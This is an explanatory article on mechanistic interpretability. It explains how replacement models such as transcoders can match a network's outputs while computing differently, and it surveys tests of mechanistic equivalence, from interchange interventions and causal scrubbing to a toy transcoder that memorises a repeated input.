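# When making a neural network interpretable changes the network being explained

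## Explaining a network through an altered copy

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, step by step, how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. This is hard to do directly on a large network, so many researchers first replace some of its layers with more readable ones, remove most of its weights, train it further under some constraint, or train a simpler network to imitate it. They then explain the resulting network, called the altered model here, in place of the original model. An explanation of the altered model holds for the original only if both reach their outputs by the same steps, which matching outputs do not show.

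### What a transformer computes

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and each layer in turn then adjusts these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Layers change it only by adding to it, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of the layers so far.

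The network alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several heads. A head computes a set of weights over the current token and the earlier ones (its attention pattern), takes a weighted average of what it extracts from those tokens, and adds the result to the current position. This lets a name at the start of a sentence affect a prediction at the end.

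MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. An MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A second matrix then shortens the list to the original length. The entries of the long list are the neurons.

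LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size before a layer uses it. Because the scaling factor depends on the whole vector, the effect of any one component depends a little on all the others, which makes it harder to trace a single influence through the network. Elhage and colleagues left LayerNorm out of their analysis for simplicity.

### Why single units are hard to read

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes it hard to explain a network by finding out what activates each neuron and following the weights from there. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the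 directions overlap slightly.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of why a network can benefit from storing more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a network must store two yes-or-no features in a single number h, and stores the value of one minus the value of the other. If only one feature is present, h is 1 or −1, and applying ReLU to h and to −h recovers both values exactly. The scheme fails only when both are present, since h is then 0, the same as when both are absent. If the features are independent and each occurs on 1% of inputs, this happens on one input in ten thousand, so rarer features cause fewer errors. Elhage and colleagues found a matching pattern in small networks trained on synthetic data. When features were always active, a network kept the most important ones, as many as it had dimensions, and dropped the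 rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them.

The hypothesis gives researchers a reason to think that altering a network might bring them closer to what it computes. If a trained network is a compressed, noisy version of a much larger and sparser one, a wide, sparse imitation could describe it more naturally. But polysemantic neurons alone do not prove the premise. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features at right angles are rotated 45 degrees relative to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, provides more direct evidence by identifying a connection inside a trained transformer that is a by-product of overlap. Removing the least effective 70% of the connections the note examined raised the model's prediction loss by only about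 0.01.

### From listing contents to imitating a computation

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a standard tool for pulling overlapping features apart. It is a separate network with one very wide hidden layer, and researchers train it on vectors h that they record at some point in the original model:

ĥ = D · ReLU(E · h + b) + c

The encoder matrix E turns h into a long list of feature activations. The decoder matrix D holds one direction per feature and adds up these directions, each scaled by its feature's activation. The terms b and c are constant offsets. Training pushes ĥ towards h while penalising activity, so that only a few features reconstruct each vector.

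A transcoder has the same shape and a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, feed it the input x of an MLP layer and train it to predict that layer's output:

ŷ = D · ReLU(E · x + b) + c, with ŷ as close as possible to MLP(x)

This change lets researchers trace connections between features in a way that SAEs do not. With one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, a researcher knows which features exist on each side, but the path between them still runs through all the neurons, and the strength of any connection changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates some later feature on one sentence. That observation does not show whether the first feature would do so on another sentence, or whether English surnames would have the same effect. Between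 two transcoder features, the direct connection is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed number, which researchers can compute from the weights as the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. Without looking at the text that activated a feature in the small language model GPT-2, Dunefsky and colleagues used this method to guess correctly that it responds to semicolons inside parenthetical citations.

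The fixed number is a property of the transcoder, though. As Shi and colleagues note, it describes the original model only to the extent that the transcoder approximates the MLP layer, and the method does not include an estimate of that error in the connections. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, describes the step from SAEs to transcoders as a switch from modelling representation to modelling computation, and says he underrated it at the time. If an SAE's features are readable and account for the activations, it is a valid description of what the activations contain. That description may be awkward for understanding what happens next, but it will not mislead. A transcoder also implies a claim about how the output is computed, which can be false even when the transcoder's features are readable and its error is small.

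Transcoders have only begun to be tested on networks where the right answer is known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a network whose MLP layers output, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors. A transcoder's directions were closer to those vectors than an SAE's were, with an average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two directions align) 52.6% higher. This is encouraging, but a transcoder is a sparse imitation, so it has the best chance of succeeding on a network built to be sparse.

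It is also unclear how badly the neurons needed replacing. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) scored single neurons and transcoder features in Google's Gemma 3 4B on how distinct the texts that activate each unit are. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on the texts that activated them most strongly, but noticeably worse across the full range of activations. So the neurons are polysemantic, but much of their polysemanticity is in their weaker activations.

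### Five ways of altering a network

Transcoders make it possible to alter a network by replacing some of its parts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders and substituted them for every MLP layer in a language model. Each transcoder feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. Training changes only the transcoders' own matrices, so the attention layers keep their original weights. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build what they call a local replacement model. It fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values the original model produced on that prompt, and it adds back the difference between the original MLP outputs and the transcoders' reconstructions of them.

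Pruning, or deleting weights, can leave every remaining weight unchanged. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) attach an on-off switch to each unit of a trained network and train only the switches. They look for the smallest set of units that still performs one narrow task, such as closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark. A unit that is off outputs its average activation whatever the input, so the weights leading into it no longer affect its output.

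Retraining a network under a constraint can change any of its weights. For example, an engineer might remove the LayerNorm steps from a trained language model and continue training until it predicts text well again. The rest of the architecture stays the same, but all the weights can change. Extra training changes a network even without any edit, so a fair comparison needs a control that gives the original model the same extra training with nothing removed. Gao and colleagues instead impose a constraint from the start of training. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, eventually leaving only about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models. Such a network has no original to be compared with, unless someone links it to an existing one.

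A bottleneck is a narrow layer through which all information must pass to reach the output. For example, an engineer can insert one between the trained body and the final decision of a classifier that identifies bird species from photographs, with one unit per named property, such as wing colour or beak shape. The engineer then trains that layer and a new decision step while keeping the body fixed. The new classifier must base its decisions on those units, whereas the original may have relied on something quite different, such as the background.

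In the remaining case, the altered model is a separate network that shares no weights with the original. In plain distillation, the original stays fixed and the new network learns to reproduce its outputs. Gao and colleagues also link the two networks' internal activations in a preliminary experiment with what they call bridges. Each bridge is a pair of trained maps that translate activations from an ordinary dense model to a weight-sparse one and back, and there is a bridge before each attention and MLP layer. Training penalises inaccurate translations. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalises them when their predictions differ from the dense model's. The sparse model and the bridges are trained together, while the dense model stays fixed.

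### Same outputs, different steps

An altered model matches the original's behaviour if their outputs agree on some set of inputs, and it is mechanistically faithful if it also reaches those outputs by the same intermediate steps. Olah illustrates the difference with sorting algorithms. Insertion sort takes the items of a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Both return the same list for every possible input, so no test of outputs can tell them apart. But a description of insertion sort is false of merge sort, and anyone who relied on it would mispredict how long merge sort takes on a large list or what a fault halfway through would do.

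The problem is worse for neural networks, because researchers can only compare outputs on a sample of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues concede that a transcoder with zero error on all its training data could still have learned a different function, which departs from the original on inputs unlike the training data (off-distribution inputs). Corrections force their local replacement model to match the original's outputs exactly on a single prompt, but this does not guarantee that the two use the same mechanism. They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away.

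Olah gives a reason to think the divergence has limits. A transcoder replaces a single layer, and its output has to match the original's at that layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms whose memory had to agree after every operation would probably have to be the same algorithm. I find this persuasive for single layers but not conclusive, because a transcoder can memorise an often-repeated training input that the original handles like any other. The argument gives little reason to expect the same limits in a distilled stand-in, which has to match only the final output.

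Shi and colleagues use a six-level scale of claims, on which the claim that a substitute preserves the model's behaviour and the claim of mechanistic faithfulness sit at different levels. Mechanistic faithfulness requires an account to predict the results of changes it was not fitted to. Formal tests of sameness mostly make such changes inside both networks and compare the effects.

### Whether the copy matches, and whether the circuit does

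Researchers usually present a circuit, a small set of connected units said to carry out one behaviour, rather than the whole altered model. The explanation can then be wrong in two ways, because the altered model may work differently from the original and the circuit may misdescribe the altered model.

The literature uses "faithful" in two senses. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) calls a circuit faithful if one can ablate (knock out) everything outside it without changing how the model behaves on the task. Ameisen and colleagues apply "mechanistic faithfulness" to the replacement model as a whole. Faithfulness in one sense is no evidence of faithfulness in the other. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for closing Python strings has 12 units and 9 connections. With each of their circuits, the model can still do the task when only the circuit is left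 running, and does much worse when only the circuit is knocked out. These checks were run on a weight-sparse model, so they don't show how any dense model closes a string.

Passing Hanna and colleagues' test is also not enough to show that a circuit describes even the model it was cut from. Drori, in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the pruning on sparse models trained on simple stories. One task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence. In the unpruned sparse model, an attention head attends to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token, but the circuit still succeeds because its few surviving units respond strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else. The circuit is small, readable and accurate, but it leaves out the sparse model's step of attending to the name.

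Which checks matter depends on how the altered model will be used. Someone who will deploy it needs to know only that the circuit describes that model. The owner of the bird classifier with the inserted layer can discard the old classifier, so how the old one distinguished a sparrow from a finch no longer matters. Replacing the original is seldom practical for large language models at present. Gao and colleagues describe their weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the leading systems. As long as people keep using the original, an explanation based only on the altered model must pass both checks.

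Researchers can treat a circuit found in the altered model as a source of hypotheses about the original. Ameisen and colleagues identify a candidate mechanism in the altered model, then strengthen or suppress the relevant features in the original and check whether the predicted effects follow. If they do, the experiment supports the mechanism even if the transcoder that suggested it is flawed. This evidence covers only what was tested, however, and their tests usually changed several features at once and checked only the direction of the effect.

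## How two networks can be shown to compute in the same way

Matching outputs are the weakest evidence that an altered model works like the original. Researchers can also compare the two models' activations after each layer, compare their outputs on unusual inputs, or change something inside both models and see whether their outputs change in the same way. Two networks that compute differently can pass any of these tests, though the last is the hardest to pass.

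### Comparing outputs and activations

Two small networks can both add three digits, a, b and c, but in different orders. Network L stores a+b and then adds c, while network R stores b+c and then adds a. Their outputs agree on every possible input, so comparing outputs can't show that they compute the sum differently.

Comparing activations can reveal the difference. On the input (4,5,7), L stores 9 and R stores 12. But the result depends on the choice of inputs. If a and c are equal in every example, as in (1,2,1) or (4,7,4), then a+b equals b+c and the stored values never differ.

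Two networks' activations can match perfectly after every layer even if the layers compute them differently. Comparing the layers' Jacobians, which describe how each output changes with each input near a given point, reveals some of these differences. Activations can also contain information that the network never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a network in which a probe (a small model trained to read information out of activations) succeeds even though the information has no effect on the output.

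When two networks are trained separately, neuron 12 in one has no particular relation to neuron 12 in the other. Researchers therefore fit a map, usually a linear one, from one network's activations to the other's and measure how well it fits. An altered model that keeps the original's residual stream doesn't need such a map.

Inputs unlike the training data help expose an imitation that relies on regularities in that data. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations looked faithful on the inputs used to find them but failed to generalise. Such inputs make no difference when comparing the outputs of L and R, because both networks do add. They do help when comparing activations, because (4,5,7) separates stored values that (1,2,1) and (4,7,4) do not.

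### Swapping a stored value

An interchange intervention replaces a value inside a network with the value the network computes on another input. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the activation at some location. They then run it on a base input, overwrite the activation there with the recorded one, and let the network finish. Geiger and colleagues introduce the method with an addition network much like L.

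Suppose the base is (1,2,3) and the source is (4,5,7). In L, the stored sum becomes 4+5 = 9, and adding the base's 3 gives 12. In R, the stored sum becomes 5+7 = 12, and adding the base's 1 gives 13. The choice of source matters, however:

| Base | Source | Output of L | Output of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2,3) | no swap | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| (1,2,3) | (4,5,7) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| (1,2,3) | (4,5,6) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 11 = 12 |

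For a base (a,b,c) and a source (a′,b′,c′), L outputs a′+b′+c and R outputs a+b′+c′. The two outputs are equal when a′−a = c′−c. If every digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely, this happens in 6.7% of swaps, so a few random swaps will almost certainly distinguish L from R. But if a equals c in every available example, the outputs always match, and no number of swaps can distinguish them.

Causal abstraction turns this kind of test into a definition. Each variable in a proposed algorithm is matched to a separate part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and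 colleagues, 2023) points out that this measure reduces to ordinary input-output accuracy if the base and source are always the same input, so comparing outputs alone is the same test without any real interventions.

The number of possible swaps grows quickly. Three digits allow 1,000 inputs, and therefore a million pairs of base and source. For a language model, researchers can test only a sample of the possible swaps.

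Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences contain complicated combinations of quantifiers and negations, and a tree-shaped algorithm computes the right answers. A network based on BERT, an early transformer, reached 88.5% accuracy on the test set, and its internal steps partly matched the tree. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46.3% and showed no such match. This is evidence that the method can find structure in a trained network, but it was an easy test of whether the method can tell mechanisms apart, because the outputs alone distinguished the two networks.

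A researcher can test the same algorithm on an altered model and its original, or compare the two directly by making corresponding swaps in each. Both methods require knowing which parts of the models correspond. If the altered model keeps the original's attention heads and residual stream, many of these correspondences are already known. If the two models share no weights, the researcher has to train a map between them, such as Gao and colleagues' bridges.

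### When the map does too much of the work

A flexible enough map makes the test meaningless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove under fairly weak assumptions that any network matches any algorithm perfectly if the map between them can take any form. Their maps also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised language models, which had not learned anything. The task was indirect object identification, such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary".

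Sutter and colleagues note that the problem does not arise in this general form if the map has to be linear. That restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes do not. Linear maps can also produce misleading matches. Suppose R has an early layer that carries a, b and c separately. A researcher could use a linear change of coordinates to describe that layer by a+b, b and c, and then swap only a+b. With the same base (1,2,3) and source (4,5,7), a+b becomes 9 while b stays at 2 and c at 3, so a becomes 7. R then computes 2+3 = 5, adds 7 and outputs 12, just as L does. The test would wrongly indicate that R computes a+b. One layer later, R holds only a and b+c, which do not determine a+b, so no map could produce this result for all inputs.

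Agreement under intervention is most convincing when the researcher fixes the map in advance or keeps it simple, and tests it at several layers. Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, so the map's complexity is also informative.

### Testing a whole explanation at once

An interchange intervention typically tests one or two variables. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test all the claims in an explanation together. The researcher writes the explanation as a graph of steps and specifies which part of the network carries out each step. The procedure works backwards from the output, replacing each part's activations with activations from other inputs. If the explanation assigns a step to a part, the replacement comes from a random input on which that step has the same value, but if the explanation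 treats the part as unimportant, any input can be used. If the explanation is correct, these replacements should leave the network's performance unchanged.

The developers tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. They scored explanations on a scale where 100% is the normal model's loss and 0% is the loss with randomly shuffled labels. An explanation with three claims scored 72%, and versions with only two of the claims scored 84% and 88%. They also studied induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. The simple account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35% of performance. A revised account, which let information flow along more paths, recovered 86%.

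A high causal scrubbing score can still be misleading. The method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, which is the problem with L and R when a equals c. Some networks also have parts that suppress a rule of thumb where it does not apply, and these parts only do harm on inputs where the rule works. An explanation that ignores them will score better on those inputs, which can hide its other omissions.

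Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, later wrote that he thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples. He recommended judging interpretability methods by how well they perform on practical tasks instead. He said the low scores were a large part of why Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability, and that other researchers had little incentive to adopt a test that made their explanations look bad.

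### Comparing models without explaining them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether one can tell that two models share a mechanism without first working out what it is. If so, a researcher could study a small model and apply the explanation to a large one. Their algorithm, Congruity, takes two models, A and B, and repeats these steps:

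1. Make two variants of A and two of B by changing components that do not affect the behaviour in question. The variants of a model should keep its mechanism.
2. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their hidden activations.
3. Take a variant of A and measure its distance from the other variant of A and from a variant of B. The distance is the error that remains when a linear map translates one set of activations into the other, in both directions. Add 1 to the total if the other variant of A is at least as close as the variant of B, and 0 otherwise.
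4. Do the same starting from a variant of B.

After n rounds with a total of s, the result is 1 − |s/n − 1|. If A and B share a mechanism, a variant should be no closer to its sibling than to a variant of the other model. The sibling is then closer in about half the comparisons, so each round adds about 1 on average and the result is close to 1. If the sibling is always closer, each round adds 2 and the result is 0. If it is closer 90% of the time, s/n is 1.8 and the result is 0.2.

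The formula can give a high score to models that differ. This can happen when A's variants form a tight cluster and B's are scattered widely around it. A variant of A is then always closest to its sibling, but a variant of B is closer to A's cluster than to its sibling. Each round scores 1, so the final score is also 1, the maximum. In their theoretical analysis, Sun and Toneva also identify wide scatter among one model's variants as a case in which the comparison can fail.

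Sun and Toneva calibrated Congruity on networks with known mechanisms. The task was to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of the numbers 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for it by hand. Four sort the numbers and then check the sorted list, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate, and the other two look for duplicates. They compiled each algorithm into a transformer and produced 100 variants of it, with different sizes and weights. To keep the mechanism constant, they used a form of interchange intervention training, which trains a network to respond to swaps as a given algorithm would and is described in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). All 600 models were at least 96% accurate.

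Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm and low otherwise. It averaged 0.43 within the group of four sorting algorithms, and only 0.01 between that group and the two that look for duplicates. Congruity distinguished models with nearly identical outputs and also reflected similarities between some of the algorithms.

The next test used language models and the indirect object task. Earlier studies had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 share one circuit for this task, while the Pythia models share a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model and compared activations on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, even though the models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. However, two of the smaller Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva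 had only a tentative explanation.

Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. Comparing GPT-2's ordinary next-token prediction with its part-of-speech labelling gave 0.48, slightly above the average among the sorting algorithms. That score is not enough to conclude that GPT-2 uses about half the same mechanism for both tasks.

Congruity requires a list of components that one can change without affecting the behaviour, but not a complete circuit. A mistake in the list could produce variants that no longer share a mechanism. The choice of changes also determines the level of detail at which the algorithm compares the models. For GPT-2 and Pythia, the lists came from circuits that earlier studies had identified, so this experiment did not test the method on unexplained models.

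Sun and Toneva did not compare a model with an altered copy of itself. Congruity would be a poor test of a copy built from transcoders, because transcoders are trained to reproduce the original's activations. The activations would probably be similar whether or not the transcoders compute them in the same way as the original.

### One network, many valid explanations

Showing that two networks share a mechanism assumes that each has a single mechanism to compare. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the standard criteria pick out a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

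Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations, or ways to assign logic gates to its neurons that fit the activations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that matched them. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. One circuit can therefore fit several algorithms, and one algorithm can fit several parts of the same network.

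Méloux and colleagues found more circuit interpretations in larger networks. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

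These are toy networks, and most have far more capacity than they need. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studies pre-trained language models from three families and tests every subset of the neuron groups that a typical demonstration would report. Alternative groups were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high. The problem extends to real language models, but it may be milder for the behaviours they perform most reliably.

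Part of the ambiguity comes from weak tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which a network copies its input X to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, but so does a circuit with only B, and the two are equally small, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help. But if a researcher sets B to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1 and the circuit with only A outputs 0. Once the test includes interventions on each component, only the circuit with both A and B fits. Real language models have similar redundancy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that when researchers ablate important attention heads, backup heads can contribute more to compensate.

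Even with better interventions, one must still choose a level of detail at which to compare two networks. Sun and Toneva prove that if any level is allowed, two models with the same outputs always count as equivalent, because at the coarsest level each model is a single step from input to output, and those steps are identical. L and R, for example, are equivalent at that level but differ one level down.

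It is misleading to speak of "the" mechanism of a network without specifying the level of description and the interventions. This matters less for comparing two models than for explaining one. A researcher can make the same set of interventions in the original and altered models and check whether the effects agree, even if several algorithms would describe those effects equally well. Finding one algorithm that fits both models is weaker evidence that they compute in the same way, because each may also fit many algorithms that the other does not.

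### Does faithfulness matter if the predictions are right?

Researchers also disagree about whether mechanistic faithfulness matters for its own sake. Some care about it only because an unfaithful model may make wrong predictions on new inputs. On this view, anyone who calls a cross-layer transcoder unfaithful should point to inputs on which its output is very different from the original's. If there are none, it is unclear what harm comes from the transcoder using different steps than the original.

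Others think faithfulness requires more than matching outputs, because two models can agree on every input and still work differently, like the two sorting algorithms in Olah's example. If the altered model is meant to show how the original solves a task, it fails when it works differently, even if all its predictions match.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar choice. A pragmatist can accept several incompatible explanations as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. Physicists likewise accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Having several incompatible explanations may not satisfy someone who wants to understand what the network is actually doing.

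Much of the disagreement goes away if "predictions" includes predictions about interventions. An engineer who relied on an explanation of L while editing R's stored sum would predict 12 and get 13, an error that no ordinary input would have revealed. Knowing the steps also helps someone who cares only about outputs, because nobody can test every new input in advance. If no input or intervention could distinguish two models, it would be hard to say what calling one unfaithful to the other meant.

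How much faithfulness is enough depends on the use. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and let the researcher choose which interventions to test and how to score them. They suggest that safety might require a perfect match on some kinds of input and a looser one on others. Extensive tests on new inputs may be enough for someone who only wants to predict the outputs of an unmodified model. Someone who plans to edit the model, or to monitor its internal steps for signs of trouble, also needs evidence from interventions on those steps.

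## A transcoder that memorises what the original does not

The simplest altered model is a language model with one MLP layer replaced by a transcoder. Researchers had good evidence by 2024 that such a model behaves much like the original. A year later, Olah built a small example in which a transcoder produces the right output by a method the original does not use.

### The evidence from 2024

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Training minimised the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP layer's, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations (an L1 penalty), which keeps most features at zero. They tested each transcoder by replacing its MLP layer with it and running the model on 3.2 million tokens of web text. They recorded how much worse the model predicted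 the next token and how many features were active per token. For a given number of active features, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs trained on the outputs of the same layers, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size.

However, Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, and not everyone got the same result. Shi and colleagues cite the Gemma Scope release, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, which reports that transcoders did worse than SAEs at all six layers tested in the 2B model.

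The transcoder features were also about as easy to interpret as the SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined the texts that activated 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a larger advantage for transcoders. They also reduced the reconstruction error by adding a linear path directly from the transcoder's input to its output.

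The most detailed test used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a number above 37. One MLP layer plays a large part in this behaviour. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only a few of the layer's neurons, or a few of the transcoder's features, and set the rest to zero. When they kept fewer than 24, the features preserved the behaviour better than the neurons did. The most important features responded to years in a certain range and made later years more likely. They said only that the layer may work approximately like this, and even the full transcoder did not quite match the original's performance.

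These results concern the altered model's outputs and how readable the transcoder's features are. None of the tests changed the inputs to the transcoder and the MLP layer in the same way to see whether they respond alike. Researchers still rely on evidence from outputs and readable features. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces 32 MLP layers in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] with transcoders and generates images from 512 prompts. It concludes that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis because the images look much like the original model's.

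### What the connection weights leave out

The derivation of the fixed connection weights between transcoder features shows how they can fail to describe the original. Suppose a later feature has encoder direction e. The contribution of an earlier MLP layer to that feature is e · MLP(x), which can be split up as follows, leaving out a constant:

e · MLP(x) = Σⱼ zⱼ (dⱼ · e) + e · (MLP(x) − TC(x))

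Here TC(x) is the output of the earlier layer's transcoder, and zⱼ and dⱼ are the activation and decoder direction of its feature j. Dunefsky and colleagues keep the sum and drop the last term, assuming that the transcoder is a good enough approximation. But a transcoder's error can be small overall and still large along the direction e. The derivation also holds only if the later feature is already active, so it does not show that the earlier feature would activate it.

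Reducing the error to zero would not fully solve the problem. The total contribution would be right, but it would be broken down into the transcoder's features, and the original may have built the same total from different parts.

### A network that computes absolute values

The original model in Olah's example takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It does this exactly, with two ReLU units per number:

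|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

If xᵢ is −0.4, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.4. The result for each number depends only on that number. In the training data, each number is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random value between −1 and 1.

Transcoders trained on this data recovered the original's units almost exactly. Olah used a variant of the L1 penalty that levels off for large activations, so it comes closer to counting the active features. With the ordinary penalty, the transcoders learned duplicate features.

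He then changed the training data so that a fraction of the examples were all the same input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). When p made up 5% of the examples, the transcoder developed a feature that has no counterpart in the original:

p · ReLU(λ p · x − b)

This feature measures how closely the input matches p and, if the match is close enough, outputs a multiple of p. The constants λ and b set how steeply it responds and how close the match must be. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The transcoder still had a feature for each of the first three numbers, but the encoder directions of those features had rotated so that p no longer activated them.

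### Why the transcoder memorises p

The original uses three units on p, one for each 1. A transcoder that copied these units would need three active features on p, but a transcoder with a datapoint feature for p needs only one to produce the correct output. This saves two active features each time p occurs, or 0.1 per example on average if p makes up 5% of the data.

Datapoint features need both repetition and a sparsity penalty to form. If p were not repeated, it would almost never appear in training, so a feature for it would barely reduce the average penalty. Without the penalty, activating three features would add no more to the loss than activating one. Olah varied both and found that their product determined whether datapoint features formed. This makes sense because the average reduction is the frequency of p times the penalty avoided on each occurrence.

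To compare many transcoders, Olah scored each feature on its output at p, using a measure he describes as crude. The score is the output's length along p's direction minus the largest of its first three numbers, with negative results counted as zero. A feature that outputs (1, 1, 1) scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73, while one that outputs (1, 0, 0) scores zero because its length along p, about 0.58, is less than 1.

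A datapoint feature can be accurate, because the original may have memorised the input too. The term comes from *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), in which Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of 10,000 numbers into two and then reconstruct them. The networks stored individual examples when trained on few of them, but stored five of the underlying features when trained on many. In an extension published with the paper, Adam Jermyn found that repeating one example five times in a dataset of 30,000 was enough for it to displace one of those five features.

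Large language models have very likely also memorised some of their training data, and a faithful transcoder should have features for it. Researchers who find a datapoint feature in a language model's transcoder therefore cannot tell from the feature alone whether the original model memorised the text or only the transcoder did. In Olah's example they can tell, because the original's formula is known.

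### How the two networks differ near p

Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2, so the datapoint feature is p · ReLU(p · x − 2). At x = p, p · x is 3, and the feature correctly outputs 1 for each of the first three numbers. At x = (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, …), p · x is 2.7, so the feature outputs 0.7 where the original outputs 0.9.

The rotated features can add errors of their own. Suppose the feature for the first number is ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), and the features for the second and third follow the same pattern. All three are then inactive at p. The table shows the first three numbers of some inputs and outputs:

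| Input | Original | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |

Inputs like the two the transcoder gets wrong are rare. If each number is nonzero in 5% of the random examples, at least two of the first three are nonzero in fewer than 1%. Large errors on such inputs would barely affect the average error that researchers usually report.

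### Comparing Jacobians

The difference is visible in the two networks' Jacobians at p itself. In the original, each output depends only on its own input, so the part of the Jacobian for the first three numbers is the identity matrix. In the transcoder, each of the three outputs is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 near p, so all nine entries are 1. Lowering the first number from 1 to 0.99 therefore changes one output of the original but three outputs of the transcoder. Comparing Jacobians is thus a kind of intervention test that uses very small changes to the layer's input.

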